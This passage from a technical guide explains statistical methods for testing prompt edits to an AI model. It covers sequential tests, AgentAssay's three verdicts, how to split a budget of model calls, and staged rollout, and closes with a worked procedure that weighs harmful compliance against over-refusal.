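Suppose a prompt should pass the test if its true pass rate is 95% and fail it if the rate is 85%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each result changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely it is at 85% than at 95%:

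- A pass adds ln(0.85 / 0.95), or −0.111.
- A failure adds ln(0.15 / 0.05), or +1.099.

The team accepts the prompt when the total falls to ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94, and rejects it when the total rises to +2.94. From the start, it takes 27 straight passes to accept the prompt or three straight failures to reject it. Each failure cancels about ten passes.

The test takes about 52 items on average if the true rate is 95%, 38 if it is 85%, and 66 if it is 90%, so a suite of 50 will often run out before the test reaches a decision. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 90 items. In the example, the new prompt's 45 passes and five failures add up to +0.49, which is near the middle of the range between the two stopping thresholds.

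The calculation assumes that every result is independent and has the same chance of passing. This holds for items drawn at random from one population, but not for repeated trials on a few items. Twenty-seven passes on one easy request show only that the model handles that request. The order must also be random, because a suite that starts with its easiest items could produce 27 straight passes even with a poor prompt. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that a stopping rule can also become invalid if testers choose items based on earlier results or if the model changes during the test.

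Stopping an ordinary test early raises the false alarm rate. If a team checks for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 14%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use Pocock's method, which sets one stricter threshold for every check, a p-value of about 0.016 when there are five. On a large benchmark of vision-language models, they could stop after 20% of the items and still estimate each score to within 2.5 points. But their method started with 600 items, so a small suite can't expect similar savings. Savings from early stopping also depend on how hard the comparison is, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, and small differences between prompts are hard to detect.

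### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* uses both fixed and sequential tests and gives one of three verdicts. A prompt passes if the whole Wilson interval for its pass rate is at or above a chosen threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the new prompt's 45 passes in 50 are inconclusive, because the interval runs from 79% to 96%. The same 90% pass rate would still be inconclusive on 100 items but would pass on 200. A person reviews inconclusive results.

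The third verdict improves on pass and fail because it stops a team from treating a lack of evidence as a result. The tool's regression check is less suitable for a fixed suite because it uses tests for two separate groups, which ignore the pairing of items. It also passes a non-significant result when power is high enough, which is a weaker standard than ruling out a loss beyond a margin.

*AgentAssay*'s reported reduction in trials needs more caution. In its experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, or 78% fewer. But the pass rate was 100% throughout, so every run stopped as early as a passing run could. For an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, the paper's formula predicts a reduction of about 52%. The pass rate never dropped in the experiments, so they don't show how often the shorter test would catch a drop. Tests with deliberately introduced regressions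 were still in preparation.

A second claim is that "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize features such as tool use and reply length, detected changes 86% of the time when pass/fail tests detected none. The pass rate hadn't dropped, so the pass/fail tests had no regression to find. A change in style may be worth investigating, but it isn't necessarily a fault. The claim of 100% savings comes from analyzing stored records instead of running the agent. That works for checking old behavior, but as the paper acknowledges, detecting a regression in a new version requires running that version.

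### Dividing a budget of model calls

With a fixed budget, a team can buy new items, more trials per item or more gradings per reply. A pilot can supply the variances needed to choose. Let D² be the data variance, P² the prediction variance from the replies and the grader together, K the number of trials per prompt and L the cost of writing and labeling an item, measured in model calls. The number of trials that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

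K = √( (P² / D²) × (L / 2) )

If new items were free, one trial on each would always be best, because a new item reduces both kinds of noise. Repeated trials become worthwhile when labels are expensive or the model is inconsistent. With the variances assumed earlier for the 50-item example (0.04 from data and 0.12 from prediction) and items that cost as much as 20 calls, the formula gives 5.5 trials. A budget equivalent to 1,500 calls would buy:

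| Trials per prompt | Items | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 57 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 50 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 37 | 3.7 points |

Anything from three to ten trials per item is nearly as good as the best number, so a rough pilot is enough. If the two variances were swapped, the best number would be about two. A pilot can use 30 to 50 items, with three trials of each under both prompts and every reply graded twice to measure grader noise.

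The best number of gradings per reply is

√( (grader variance / reply variance) × (cost of a reply / cost of a grading) )

If the grader accounts for 0.03 of the 0.12 and a grading costs as much as a reply, this is about 0.6, so the team should grade each reply once and spend the rest on trials or items. If gradings cost a tenth as much, it should grade each reply about twice. Neither formula covers errors that a grader repeats every time. The team has to set aside part of the budget for human labels to find those.

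### Borderline items and graded scores

A team can also choose items whose pass rates change more when the prompt is edited. Suppose an edit raises the odds of a correct response by 65% on every item. An item that passes 50% of the time would then pass 62% of the time, while one that passes 98% of the time would rise only to 98.8%. Even though results on the first item are noisier, the team would need about 19 times as many trials on the second to detect the edit's effect equally well.

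Borderline items are therefore useful for testing whether an edit has any effect and in which direction. They don't show how large the effect is for users, most of whose requests are easier, so a team should keep a separate random sample for testing margins. It should also rerun the old prompt on the borderline items after selecting them, as with a suite built from past failures.

Graded scores can also reveal progress that a pass/fail grader would miss, such as a change from full to partial compliance. If a classifier gives its verdict without reasoning first, a team that runs its own model can record the probability of "flag" instead of a sampled verdict, which removes the sampling noise. The team then has to restate its margins in the new units, because a two-point change in an average score doesn't mean that the share of harmful replies changed by two points.

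### Staged rollout

Real use can provide much larger samples than a hand-built suite. In a staged rollout, the team gives the new prompt to a small, randomly chosen share of users, monitors the results and expands the release if they are good. To detect a rise in over-refusal from 2% to 3% with 80% power, the team needs about 3,800 harmless requests for each of the old and new prompts, which a busy product may receive within hours.

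A rollout provides much weaker evidence about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. If 1% of requests are harmful, 3,800 requests contain only about 38 harmful ones, and each failure is a harmful reply to a real user. The team should therefore test harmful requests before release and use the rollout mainly to measure over-refusal. It should assign each user, rather than each message, to one prompt and treat each user's requests as related items. It also needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks. People should label a sample of replies, since complaints reveal only some wrongful refusals.

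Monitoring can also improve the suite, because each confirmed failure from a rollout can become a test item for developing the next prompt. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers inspect records of an agent's behavior while debugging but rarely turn what they learn into automated tests.

### A complete procedure for the 50-item example

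The team in the example could combine these methods as follows.

1. Before testing, the team writes down its rule. It will ship only if the data rule out a two-point rise in harmful compliance and a five-point rise in over-refusal, each at the 5% level. A dangerous reply to any request on a short list of severe harms blocks the release, whatever the averages are.

2. It runs the old and new prompts side by side on the same model version, with the same grader, and reruns the old prompt to measure noise. About six items change in the rerun.

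3. It uses the 50 items for screening. Correct refusals rise by 20 points, with a lower limit of +6, which meets the margin. Correct answers fall by 10 points, with a 90% interval from −26 to +5, so the result for over-refusal is inconclusive.

4. It reads the eight changed items and the one harmful request that the new prompt still answers, without knowing which prompt produced each reply. The labels are correct, and the remaining failure is not on the list of severe harms. A clause in the new prompt turns out to be too broad and causes both wrongful refusals. The team narrows the clause and makes no further edits.

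5. It spends the rest of its budget on fresh items, mostly harmless ones, because over-refusal is the open question. It collects 250 harmless requests and 60 harmful ones. Both are cheap to label, so it runs each item once per prompt, for 620 calls.

6. It applies the rule it wrote down. Suppose the revised prompt fixes seven harmless requests and breaks nine. The change is −0.8 points, with a lower limit of −3.4, which is inside the five-point margin. On the harmful requests, it fixes eight and breaks one, for a gain of 11.7 points with a lower limit of about +4. No reply on the severe list is dangerous, so the team ships the prompt. If either test had been inconclusive, it would have kept the old prompt or collected more items under a stopping rule chosen in advance.

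7. It releases the prompt to 5% of users first, with the old prompt ready to restore, and expands the release once over-refusal in the two groups meets the same five-point margin. It records the measured changes and intervals for both versions of the edit, including the one it did not ship, and moves the 310 used items into its development set.
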